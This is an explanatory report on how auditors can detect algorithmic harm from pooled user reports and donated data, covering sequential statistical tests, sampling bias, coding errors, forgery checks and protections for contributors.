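Other fields have run incident databases for decades. In the United States, patients, doctors and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and officials look for vaccines with unusually frequent reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, collects complaints too, but it passes each one to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no law or enforcement action that came from analysing the CFPB's complaints together, although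 academics who did so found troubling trends. The CFPB's approach is better for a borrower who wants a reply, but it is less likely to reveal that a lending algorithm has a problem that affects a whole group of borrowers.

Choosing an administrator involves the same trade-off between access and motive as choosing an auditor. A hospital that buys an AI tool for writing up appointments is somewhere between the deployer and an outsider. It can't change the software, but it can collect doctors' corrections, warn them about particular errors and complain to the supplier. An independent organisation usually has only the reports and any pressure it can apply through the press or the courts.

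### Comparing a group's reports with its size

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to test whether a system harms one group more than average. (They call a pooled-reporting scheme an "incident database", but they explicitly leave out catalogues of accidents.) The auditor works as follows:

1. Name the system, the harm and the groups to compare. A group can be demographic, but it can also be a batch of vaccine or a colour of car.
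2. Find each group's share of the affected population.
3. Choose a threshold, β (beta), for how over-represented a group must be to cause concern.
4. After each report, update the evidence for every group.
5. Flag a group when there is strong evidence that its share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population.

Suppose renters suspect that the Hertz scanner mistakes reflections on dark cars for dents. If dark cars account for 20% of rentals but 35% of reports of wrong bills, their share of reports is 1.75 times their share of rentals.

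This doesn't mean that wrong bills are 1.75 times as common for dark cars. People who rent them may simply be quicker to complain. The ratio is the product of two things:

share of reports ÷ share of population = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. So if the ratio is at least β and relative reporting is at most *b*, the relative risk is at least β/*b*. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4, so dark cars get wrong bills at least 40% more often than the average car.

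Everything therefore depends on *b*, which the reports themselves can't reveal. Suppose 10,000 rentals led to 500 wrong bills and 100 reports, an average of one report for every five wrong bills. Dark cars account for 2,000 of the rentals and 35 of the reports. The same 35 reports could come from very different numbers of wrong bills:

| Relative reporting for dark cars (*b*) | Wrong bills for dark cars | Rate for dark cars (average 5%) | Relative risk |
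|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 8.8% | 1.75 |
| 1.25 | 140 | 7% | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 117 | 5.8% | 1.17 |
| 1.75 | 100 | 5% | 1 |
| 2 | 88 | 4.4% | 0.88 |

Once *b* reaches β, the reports can't show whether the scanner is biased. They are compatible with a scanner that treats every colour alike and, if *b* is slightly higher, with one that treats dark cars better. Mistaken complaints have the same effect, because the formula counts every report, true or false. If a motoring forum tells owners of black cars that the scanner is biased against their cars, *b* will go up.

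The auditor also needs the group's share of the population, and often only the deployer knows it. American lenders have to publish data on mortgage applications, and the government tracks who gets vaccinated, but Hertz doesn't have to publish the colours of its rental cars. If dark cars were really 25% of rentals, the ratio would fall to 1.4 and the minimum relative risk to 1.12. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on Hertz could count cars at a sample of return desks.

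Dai, Gradu and colleagues also show how to estimate an absolute rate of harm from the reports, but this requires even stronger assumptions. In their example, a group has 1.5 times its fair share of reports, its harmed members report at twice the population's average rate, and its unharmed members report at exactly the average rate. At least half of the group must then have suffered the harm. The researchers call these assumptions generous, but they're unrealistic for a rare harm. If 1% of a population suffers a harm, and only those people report it, harmed people report at 100 times the average rate. A group with 1.5 times its fair share of reports would then have a harm rate of about 1.5%. An auditor would do better to stick to relative risk.

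### Checking after every report

With only 100 reports, a share of 35% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the test wouldn't flag dark cars yet. Repeating an ordinary significance test as more reports come in raises the risk of a false alarm.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues use *sequential tests*, which allow for this. The one they favour works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and, before each report arrives, bets part of the money that it will be about a dark car. The odds are fair if dark cars' true share of reports is 35%, which is β times their share of rentals, and bad if the true share is lower. In either case, the auditor can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £200 is at most 1 in 200. If the auditor reaches £200, the likely explanation is that the true share is above 35%.

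The 1-in-200 limit applies to the whole game, however often the auditor looks at the money, so the auditor can safely check after every report. To test several groups, the auditor starts a separate £1 for each and raises the target to the number of groups divided by the acceptable risk of any false alarm. For ten groups and a 5% risk, the target is £200.

Suppose each report about a dark car multiplies the auditor's money by 1.325, and every other report multiplies it by 0.825. If half of all reports are about dark cars, the auditor will typically reach £200 after about 120 reports. If the true share is exactly 35%, the gains and losses cancel out on average. The real test also adjusts the size of each bet based on earlier reports.

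### Young men and the COVID-19 vaccine

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared 29 groups defined by age and sex, accepted a 10% risk of any false alarm and processed the reports in the order they had arrived. With β set at 2, the betting-style test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. With β at 3, it would have flagged them on 5 April, after 80 reports. Later research confirmed that young men had the highest risk.

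The test was impressively fast, and that wasn't just due to a lucky ordering of the reports. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles. But the researchers already knew about the side effect. In 2021 someone would first have had to think of testing for myocarditis, which doctors had begun to describe in case studies.

Health professionals must also report certain events to VAERS, and doctors can confirm a diagnosis such as myocarditis. A public form about an AI system would have no required reporters and no equivalent expert to confirm that a chatbot gave somebody bad advice.

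### Refused mortgages

Dai, Gradu and colleagues used American mortgage applications from 2019 in their second experiment. The Markup had found large racial disparities in approvals, even among applicants with similar finances. The researchers tested whether reports from refused applicants could have revealed which groups were worst affected. They counted a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio as a harm, and compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age at three large lenders.

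The researchers had no real reports, so they simulated them. In one version, people with healthy finances were the most likely to report. In another, everyone who had been refused reported. In the third, people with the weakest finances reported most, so many reports came from people who hadn't suffered the harm in question.

| Who reports | Largest *b* for any group | Reports before the first flag (β = 1.2) | True relative risk of the flagged group | Reports before the first flag (β = 1.8) |
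|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 |
| Everyone refused | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 |
| Mostly people with weak finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 |

These are averages over 100 shuffles with the betting-style test. The test found groups that really did suffer more refusals, even when many reports were misleading. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26, which explains why the researchers recommend starting with a low β and raising it later.

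The test performed better than its theoretical guarantee. With β at 1.2 and *b* at 2.7, the guaranteed minimum for relative risk is 0.44, which is below 1 and so doesn't ensure that flagged groups face above-average risk. The test still worked because the groups it flagged happened to have high rates of harm in this dataset, which might not be true in another. In one setting, a faster but less rigorous version of the test flagged groups whose true relative risk averaged only 1.05, meaning they were barely worse off than average.

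Dai, Gradu and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate. A flag wouldn't prove discrimination, because the harm depends on how many members of a group have a healthy debt ratio, and lenders may have had other reasons to refuse them.

### Who reports, and who doesn't

The *reporting rate* is the share of harmed people who report the harm. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, which means a reporting rate of 6%. If AI harms were reported at the same rate, 61 reports would represent about 1,000 harmed people.

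A low reporting rate slows the test but doesn't bias it if the rate is the same for everyone, because only the ratio between groups matters. The simulated mortgage applicants reported with probabilities between 10% and 100%, depending on their finances and the version of the experiment. At a reporting rate of 6%, collecting 638 genuine reports would require more than 10,000 harmed people, and many systems don't harm that many.

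Unequal reporting is the more serious problem. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite several studies of existing reporting systems in which groups reported different problems at different rates. Where many people can see the same problem, researchers can estimate such differences by counting duplicate reports. If ten people report a fallen tree in one neighbourhood and two report a similar one in another, people in the first are probably more likely to report problems. This method doesn't work for a rental bill, which usually only one person sees.

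The auditor could instead survey a random sample of renters and ask whether they were wrongly billed and, if so, whether they reported it. Suppose the survey finds 100 wrongly billed renters of dark cars, of whom 25 reported it, and 100 wrongly billed renters overall, of whom 20 did. The best estimate of the relative reporting rate is 1.25, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1, which includes 1.75, the value at which the reports support no conclusion.

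If 5% of bills are wrong, finding 100 wrongly billed renters would also mean questioning about 2,000 people. An auditor who can survey that many renters at random could compare the rates of wrong bills directly, without the reports. Pooled reports are therefore better for flagging possible problems than for measuring how common they are. An auditor can use them to choose which of 29 or 115 groups to survey, long before anyone could afford to survey them all.

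### Copied and organised reports

The test assumes that each report is independent of the others, which is often false on the internet. Dai, Raji and colleagues give the example of review bombing, in which crowds of people post hostile reviews of the same product.

A small group of people can distort the share of reports about dark cars. If 20 out of 100 reports are about dark cars, matching their share of rentals, adding 24 copied reports would raise the share to just over 35%. It would take more than that for the sequential test to flag the group, but members of a determined forum could send in enough in an afternoon. A deployer could cheat in the other direction by sending in reports about light cars.

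Honest people can cause the same problem. A news story about dark cars and the scanner might prompt hundreds of renters to check old bills. Even if all their reports were true, they would increase relative reporting for dark cars, and the auditor might mistake the effect of the publicity for a change in the scanner. Asking people how they heard about the scheme makes this easier to spot. The auditor should also repeat the test without the reports that arrived after a major story or campaign, and require a booking number to prevent duplicate reports of the same bill.

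### Official channels

A few laws now give the public somewhere to report an AI system, but they mostly cover other kinds of harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for the public and AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". These involve the most powerful models and dangers such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone, so a wrong rental bill or an unfair pay cut wouldn't qualify.

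Article 85 of the EU AI Act is broader. It lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a national market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its supervision. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this right. Complaints must be about a breach of the Act, so Article 85 doesn't cover harms that involve no breach.

Neither law creates pooled reporting as Dai, Raji and colleagues define it. McGregor wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (June 2026) that both laws require incident reports to the authorities only in the most serious cases, and that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and share such data at scale did not yet exist. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would build a shared network of records, but eight years later they mostly hadn't. Companies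 fear that a candid record of harm will be shown to a jury, and governments find it hard to collect data that could make powerful companies liable.

A bill introduced in the US Congress that month, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because officials already know how to handle those and companies object less. That's realistic, but it would leave out nearly everything that renters, drivers and shoppers have to report. A 2023 executive order by President Biden would have covered some of it by requiring the health department to set up a central repository for AI incidents that cause harm, including through bias or discrimination, but the order was revoked in January 2025.

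People who want pooled reports about a damage scanner or a pay algorithm will therefore usually have to collect them without the state's help. Money is a common obstacle. Dai, Raji and colleagues note that many outside audits depend on foundation grants, and that some well-regarded tools, such as the UberCheats browser extension, no longer exist. A scheme that closes after a year will miss any changes the deployer makes after that, so organisers should secure several years of funding before asking for reports.

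## Checking for missing people, mistakes and forgeries

When Uber examined the data behind Consumer Reports' fare study, it found three mistakes that the auditors had missed. A deployer with something to lose will usually check an audit's data that closely. It can argue that the contributors aren't typical of its users, that their records contain errors, or that somebody faked them. Auditors should test all of these objections before publishing.

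### Who agrees and who drops out

Most people refuse or give up when researchers ask for their data. In *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*, Keusch (2025) asked a Dutch panel of people aged 50 or over to donate the step counts or travel distances stored on their phones. The panel was drawn at random from the population register, so it was unusually representative to begin with. Of the 2,086 people who answered the survey, 606 were willing to donate, 354 started and 256 (12%) finished.

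Some of the loss was practical, since iPhone owners had to follow nine steps and Samsung owners 17. Among those who refused, 27% expected trouble with the process, 21% wanted to protect their privacy and 20% doubted that the data would be useful. Showing people an example of the data beforehand lowered willingness by 5 points.

Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, had more success with German Facebook users, although over half of those who agreed to share their data never did. The table also includes a German study of health apps that Keusch cites, the Character.AI users from *The Rise of AI Companions*, and a Swiss chatbot study, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026).

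| People asked | Data requested | Number | Agreed | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch adults aged 50 or over | Steps or distance travelled | 2,086 | 29% | 12% |
| German Facebook users | Facebook export | 913 | 79% | 38% |
| German iPhone owners | Apple Health export | 1,020 | 37% | 9% |
| German Samsung owners | Samsung Health export | 1,020 | 42% | 3% |
| Character.AI users | Chat logs | 1,131 | Not reported | 21% |
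| Swiss chatbot users | Chatbot data | 291 | Not reported | 65% |

The Swiss study reports a donation rate of 91.7%, but that excludes 79 people who quit before the end and seven who failed an attention check. Of the 291 people who started, 188 (65%) are known to have donated. This is still high, probably because people only had to select an option on the page to donate. An auditor should always give the rate for everyone who started.

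Promises to share files are a poor predictor of how many will arrive. In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, the correlation between people's stated willingness to share and what they did nine months later was only 0.28.

A low donation rate biases the results most when donors differ from non-donors in what the auditor wants to measure. Keusch's donors reported better health and more physical activity than the full sample, so their average step count would probably overstate the population's. But the Facebook donors used Facebook about as often as the non-donors did. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 425 of 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories also shared their records from a survey platform, and those who declined used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who agreed.

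In an audit, the most worrying difference between people who take part and people who don't is likely to be that participants more often have a grievance. For example, drivers whose pay has fallen have more reason than others to join a study of pay cuts.

### How a small bias shrinks a sample

In 2018 the statistician Meng published a formula for how far a sample's average is from the truth. It appears in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) as:

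error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population that joined, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity measured. The important term is *ρ* (rho), the correlation between joining and that quantity across the whole population. If joining is unrelated to the quantity, *ρ* is close to zero.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, which is the size of a random sample that would typically have an equally large error. This is roughly *f* / ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²). In the Oxford study of Uber, 258 of about 100,000 drivers contributed, so *f* is 0.00258. If *ρ* were 0.01, the effective sample size would be 0.00258 / (0.99742 × 0.0001), or about 26.

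A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible. Even a random draw of 258 drivers would typically give a correlation of about 0.003 in one direction or the other, by luck alone. But when so few people join, a small correlation can come from a large difference in who joins. Suppose exactly half of all drivers lost pay:

| How much likelier drivers who lost pay were to join | Share of contributors who lost pay | *ρ* | Effective sample size |
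|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 54.5% | 0.005 | 121 |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 0.010 | 25 |
| 2 times | 66.7% | 0.017 | 9 |
| 3 times | 75% | 0.025 | 4 |

Recruiting more drivers in the same way wouldn't help. With 2,580 contributors and the same 1.5-fold difference, the result would still be 60%, but the usual margin of error would shrink from 6 points to 2, so the auditor would be more confident in a wrong answer.

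*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives an example of this problem from polling. Surveys before the 2016 US election had 2.3 million responses, but a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and voting for Donald Trump made them no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 honest voters.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to critics of large COVID-19 surveys, objects that *ρ* covers only sampling bias and doesn't help to judge whether a survey can track trends. That's fair, because a survey that the same kinds of people join every month can measure the change correctly even if it gets the level wrong. This is less reassuring for a pay audit, since drivers may have joined because their pay fell.

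An auditor normally can't calculate *ρ*, because that requires the true answer, though *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) explains how to estimate it once the other values in the formula are known. An auditor can still work out how strong the bias would have to be to overturn a finding. In the Oxford study, 93 of the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years earned less per hour after dynamic pricing. If the true share were only half, drivers who lost pay must have been 4.4 times as likely to join the study as other drivers (93 divided by 21). That's possible in a study that recruited through a campaign group, but the bias would have to be very strong.

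The same study found that 54% of drivers kept less than 75% of the fare on average. If those drivers were only 1.2 times as likely as others to join, that would be enough to produce the majority, so this finding is much weaker evidence about drivers in general.

### Weighting and bounds

Weighting gives more influence to contributors from underrepresented groups. If 30% of all drivers work nights but only 15% of contributors do, each night driver counts twice and each day driver counts 0.82 times. If 80% of the night drivers and 50% of the day drivers lost pay, the estimated share of drivers who lost pay is 54.5% without weighting and 59% with it.

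This corrects for the shortage of night drivers, but it assumes that the night drivers who joined resemble those who didn't. If angry drivers on both shifts were more likely to join, both percentages are too high, and weighting by shift won't lower them. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a 2024 US election poll whose organisers had matched respondents to the population. Non-response bias remained, and states with bigger samples had bigger errors in Trump's vote share.

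An auditor needs information about the people who didn't contribute. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends combining the request for data with a questionnaire. The most useful question is about the outcome itself, such as "Has your hourly pay fallen this year?", and it should come before the request. Keusch could detect the bias towards active people only because everyone had already answered questions about their activity.

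More complicated corrections can make it harder to see what has been left out. *The Rise of AI Companions* uses a Heckman model, which estimates who donates and adjusts the results to match. Donors had lower well-being and disclosed more to chatbots, but the model's equation for donating includes only gender, age, relationship status and how long people had used the service. A Heckman model can allow for reasons for donating that are missing from this equation, but only under strong assumptions. The paper's text also reports that donors were heavier users, while its table has the opposite sign.

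When most people respond but the rest may have had reasons for not responding that are connected to the outcome, bounds represent the uncertainty better than a weighted estimate. Suppose an auditor asks 400 randomly chosen renters for their bills, 300 reply, and 60 of those have a wrong bill. The rate among replies is 20%. If none of the 100 missing renters had a wrong bill, the rate among all 400 is 15%, and if all of them did, it is 40%. Assuming that the missing renters' rate is between half and twice the rate among replies narrows the range to 17.5–25%, and readers who disagree with that assumption can substitute another.

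Bounds are too wide to be useful when response rates are low. If half of Keusch's 256 donors had some condition, the share in the full sample could be anywhere from 6% to 94%. In that case, it's better to report how strong the bias would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Mistakes in the records

Some mistakes are less obvious than picking the wrong box of cereal, as some Instacart volunteers did. Two people may have different versions of an app, so contributors should record the version number. A phone may show local time while a data export uses universal time, so British records differ by an hour in summer but match in winter. People also send the same screenshot twice, or a driver and a passenger both report one trip. Matching trip numbers catches these duplicates more reliably than matching names.

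The best way to find such errors is to compare two records of the same event. Suppose drivers send screenshots of their pay for 200 trips, and an auditor compares them with Uber's exports. If 188 match to the penny, the agreement rate is 94%, give or take about 3 points. The auditor should then examine the other 12. Perhaps software dropped a digit when reading seven screenshots, a clock error matched three exports to the wrong trip, and two drivers received less than Uber recorded. The first ten are mistakes to fix, but the last two may be the audit's most important finding.

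*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* uses the same approach to detect when people used ChatGPT to answer surveys. The researchers looked for ChatGPT messages sent while a survey was in progress and used a language model to classify whether those messages had helped with the answers. The model's classifications agreed well with human judgements of 100 survey submissions (kappa = 0.76).

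Screenshots that need interpretation should go to two people who code them separately. Their agreement rate can be misleading if what they're looking for is rare. Suppose two coders look for damage in 100 photographs of cars. They both see it in two, neither sees it in 92, and they disagree about six. They agree on 94% of the photographs but on only two of the eight in which either saw damage. If each saw damage in five, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.37. The coding rules clearly need work, which would not be apparent from the 94% alone.

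Two coders can also make the same mistake, so the auditor should include some cases with known answers. *The Rise of AI Companions* tested computer-generated topics by mixing one conversation summary from another topic into a group of five. People identified the misplaced summary 93–98% of the time. An audit could include 20 photographs of cars that a mechanic has already inspected. If a coder gets two wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 32%, so 20 cases are enough to reveal a careless coder but too few to measure a careful coder's error rate precisely.

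All these checks should cover a random selection of records, including ones that look right. An auditor who rechecks only the results that contradict the claim will correct only the mistakes that count against it.

### How easy is it to fake a record?

In January 2026, someone claiming to be a software engineer at a food-delivery company posted on Reddit that the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and offered the most desperate ones worse pay. The post got 86,000 upvotes. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how the poster then sent a journalist a photo of an Uber Eats badge and an 18-page technical document. The document initially fooled the journalist, who admits to wishful thinking.

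Google's Gemini found a hidden watermark in the badge, showing that a Google AI tool had made or edited it. The source vanished when the journalist asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, and a former ride-hailing engineer found mistakes in the document. The watermark check worked only because the forger happened to use a Google tool, while the other two checks would have worked with any tool.

Software for spotting AI-made images isn't good enough to replace such checks. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao et al., 2026) tested 14 detectors and three general AI models on 20,000 images full of text, mostly screenshots. None was right more than 80% of the time. The most accurate detector caught 76% of the fakes but flagged 17.5% of the genuine images. If 20 of an audit's 1,000 screenshots were fake, it would catch about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 172 genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would wrongly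 flag only about 12, but would miss half of the fakes. Newer models may do better, but forgers also have newer image generators.

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond Natural Images* that detectors do worse on photographed documents, such as receipts, than on ordinary photos. Dense text made fakes easier to detect in their study, but in *TextFake* it made them harder for most methods to detect. The studies used different kinds of images, so an auditor shouldn't rely on either pattern.

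Many forgeries don't need AI. Anyone can change a price on a web page with a browser's built-in tools and then take a screenshot, which will have no AI traces to detect. A chat transcript saved as text is even easier to alter. A genuine transcript can also mislead if the user told the chatbot earlier in the conversation what to say, so the auditor should ask for the whole conversation and any custom instructions.

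Contributors may also get a chatbot to write their diary entries or survey answers. In the ChatGPT study, chatbot help appeared in 1% of 712,930 survey submissions, but 5% of the people were responsible for 64% of the cases. The study could have missed help from other chatbots. Still, this concentration is a reason to look for suspicious contributors as well as suspicious entries.

### Ways to authenticate a record

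| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original, uncropped file | The context, and often the device and time | Anyone can edit the time and device details |
| Screen video in which the contributor reloads the page | The content survives a reload, which removes simple edits | Software can change the page again, or alter the video |
| Live call in which the auditor chooses the steps | The contributor didn't prepare that exact result in advance | Later readers have to trust the auditor |
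| C2PA credential, a signed history of a file | How someone created and edited the file | Whether the event happened |
| Hash deposited with a third party | The file hasn't changed since the deposit | Whether it was genuine to begin with |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed by a certain time | When someone made it, and whether it is genuine |
| Web proof | A particular server sent this content | Whether other people would get the same content |

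C2PA credentials are of limited use for screenshots because capturing the screen can strip them from an image, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*. They also warn that image generators can now keep details consistent across several pictures, so matching images are weak corroboration if they all come from one person. Matching records from strangers, such as the identical baskets in the Instacart audit, are much more convincing, because a forger would have to recruit accomplices.

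A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can practically make another file with the same code. A contributor can deposit the hash with a lawyer or university without revealing the file, and anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash to check that the file hasn't changed. A dishonest contributor could deposit hashes of ten versions and reveal only the most useful one, so the lawyer or university should also record how many hashes each person deposits.

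To create a trusted timestamp, a service signs the hash together with the time. The method follows a public standard, RFC 3161, and free software for it exists. CNCF (2025), a foundation that supports open-source software, announced in February a production-ready version of one such tool after a security audit. Timestamps are most valuable when they predate the dispute. If the programmer who complained about Claude Code had timestamped each day's logs in January, it would be hard to argue that anyone had altered them in April to support the complaint.

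Only a web proof links content to the server that sent it. An ordinary secure connection can't prove to an outsider that the server sent the content, because the user's computer and the server share the keys that protect their messages. The user could therefore write a fake reply afterwards and protect it with the same keys.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) outlines the solution. The contributor's computer and a separate computer, the notary, connect to the website jointly, so that neither can complete the session alone. Only the contributor can read the content, but the notary signs a sealed record of it. The contributor can then reveal the price of the eggs while hiding their home address, and a reader can check the revealed part against the notary's signature.

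The open-source project TLSNotary (2026) makes software for this. In April 2026 it introduced a faster "proxy" mode, in which the verifier (the party checking the session) passes the encrypted traffic between the contributor and the website. But websites may block the verifier's connection, and someone who controls the network could trick the verifier into connecting to a fake site. The slower mode avoids the blocking by using the contributor's own connection.

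An auditor who acts as the verifier doesn't have to trust the contributor. Instacart, absent from the session, would still have to trust that the two hadn't colluded. TLSNotary acknowledges that anyone outside the session has to rely on a notary, so an audit that expects its findings to be disputed should use a notary that neither side controls. TLSNotary's January 2026 release was also still an alpha, an early test version.

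Live sessions, original files and hashes deposited the same day are enough for most audits. A web proof is worth the extra work when a claim depends on only one or two records. A single fake record can make it look as if something happens when it doesn't, but it will barely change an average across 193 baskets.

### What an audit report should disclose

*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes a framework that sorts errors in donated data into representation (who is missing) and measurement (what is wrong with the data). An audit report should cover both, and should deal separately with forgery. Here is what a deployer's own statistician would need in order to judge it:

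| Disclose | What a hostile reader can check |
|---|---|
| The claim and analysis plan, with their dates and any later changes | Whether the auditor chose the measure after seeing the results |
| Who paid for the audit, who recruited contributors, the exact invitation and any payment | Whether the invitation attracted people with a grievance |
| The number of people who saw the invitation, agreed, started, sent records and sent usable ones | Where people dropped out |
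| Every reason for excluding a record, with a count and the result if those records stay in | Whether exclusions created the finding |
| How contributors compare with non-contributors and with the whole population | Which groups are missing |
| Results with and without weights | How much depends on the weighting |
| Bounds, or how much likelier affected people would have to be to join to overturn the result | Whether a plausible bias could explain the finding |
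| Times with time zones, app versions, devices and settings | Whether the records are comparable |
| Coding rules, agreement between coders and errors on planted cases | Whether someone else would read the records the same way |
| How often two records of the same event disagreed, and how the auditor settled each case | Whether the auditor favoured one side |
| How many records passed, failed or skipped each authenticity check, and who ran it | How much rests on trust in the contributors or the auditor |
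| The code, the hashes and as many of the records as privacy allows, with reasons for withholding the rest | Whether the published numbers follow from the records |
| The deployer's objections and any corrections | Whether the conclusion survived them |

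## Protecting contributors and staying within the law

Uber found the mistakes in Consumer Reports' fare study by working out which customers the anonymous records belonged to. Those volunteers risked little, but a driver identified in the same way could lose their livelihood. When an auditor publishes records so that others can check the findings, the deployer can match them against its own database.

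Suppose 300 trips start in a city every minute, with fares spread evenly between £10 and £20. If the auditor publishes a trip's exact minute and fare, an average of only 0.3 other trips will match it, so the company could usually tell whose it was. Rounding the time to the hour and the fare to the pound leaves about 1,800 matching trips. But a handful of rounded trips listed under one driver's code would again identify the driver. The auditor should therefore publish trips without the codes, or publish only totals, and let an outside expert inspect the full records under a confidentiality agreement.

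### Losing an account or a job

FairFare dropped its plan to question passengers because drivers reasonably feared deactivation. American labour law protects employees who discuss their pay with one another, but it doesn't cover independent contractors, which is how Uber classifies its drivers there. Records that workers receive anyway, such as payslips, are the safest to use, because having one doesn't reveal that a worker is contributing to an audit. Employees who copy files from a work computer take a bigger risk, because the employer can treat the copying as misconduct.

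Contributors may lose their accounts, which is a nuisance with a grocery app but a disaster for someone who runs a business through Instagram. They should know this before they agree to take part, and should download their data first, because they may lose the evidence if the account is closed.

### Private lives, including other people's

People often don't know what is in the files they donate. *Beyond data transactions* (Gomez Ortega, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 116 people with voice assistants, about half of whom didn't know that the company permanently stored recordings of them. Researchers usually ask for consent before donors have seen their files, so donors agree without a clear idea of what they are sharing. Gomez Ortega and colleagues had 22 Google Assistant users explore their recordings during the donation and reconsider whether to take part. The group was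 small, but asking for consent again after donors have seen their files is fairer and takes little effort.

Someone who donates their ChatGPT history cannot consent for the other people mentioned in it. The donor may have typed in a partner's diagnosis or a colleague's salary. The best protection is to process the file on the donor's own device and send only what the audit needs, such as the number of times the chatbot discouraged the donor from seeing a doctor. Because the chats stay on the device, nobody else can check that count.

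Collecting less also makes forgeries harder to detect, because original, uncropped files are easier to check. As a reasonable compromise, the contributor can keep the original, deposit its hash with a third party and send the auditor a cropped copy.

An auditor should never collect login details, because anyone who has them can use the account as if they were its owner. BrandTotal, a marketing firm that rewarded people for sharing the adverts they saw online, had two products that sent users' Instagram access credentials to its server for about four months.

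Names should be in a separate file from the records, preferably held by a different organisation, and a random code should connect the two. Contributors should also keep a copy of their code, so they can still withdraw after the auditor has destroyed the list of names. The consent form should give a last date for withdrawal, since nobody can remove a person from results already published.

Separate storage limits the damage from a leak, but a court can order both organisations to hand over their files. An auditor needs a plan for such a subpoena before collecting anything. The plan should include a named lawyer who will try to narrow the demand, a way to warn contributors, a schedule for deleting data, and a rule for stopping the deletion.

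That last rule matters because courts can punish the deletion of evidence. BrandTotal automatically deleted its debugging logs after 30 days, and it kept doing so after Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued it. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided that a jury could hold the loss against BrandTotal. Consent forms should therefore explain that a legal dispute may delay deletion, and auditors can keep data out of reach of a subpoena only by never holding it.

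### Two projects that ended in 2021

New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension called Ad Observer, which copied the adverts Facebook showed them and information about why they were shown each one. Facebook told the researchers in summer 2020 that the extension would break its terms, and sent a formal letter that October. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts.

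*Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021) set out Facebook's case. Clark said the extension scraped usernames, adverts and links to profiles, evaded Facebook's detection systems, and collected data about people who hadn't installed it. The researchers had also declined Facebook's offer of a data set on the targeting of election adverts, which Facebook described as more comprehensive than their own. Clark linked the decision to a privacy programme that Facebook ran under an FTC order.

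The FTC rejected that link. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) told Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research, and noted that Facebook had since admitted its claim was inaccurate. Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton computer scientist quoted in CJR's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*, said the order restricted how Facebook shared data but didn't stop users from volunteering their own.

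Facebook had a better argument in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, after which it paid a $5 billion fine. People who installed an app had also handed over their friends' data. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is Eager to be the Arbiter of Truth About Itself*, the people who hadn't consented to Ad Observer were advertisers, whose adverts were already public. In *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*, Mozilla reports that it reviewed the extension twice and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about friends. Mozilla wasn't neutral, because it had been encouraging people to use Ad Observer, but anyone could check the extension's public code.

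The project also poses a risk to the volunteers' own privacy, because the reason Facebook gives for showing an advert can reveal something about the person who sees it. That risk makes informed consent important, but it doesn't justify closing the project.

Facebook's alternative data set might have been larger, but Facebook controlled it. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that had its own dispute with the company, reported that almost half the British adverts in Facebook's public Ad Library had disappeared in December 2019, days before a general election.

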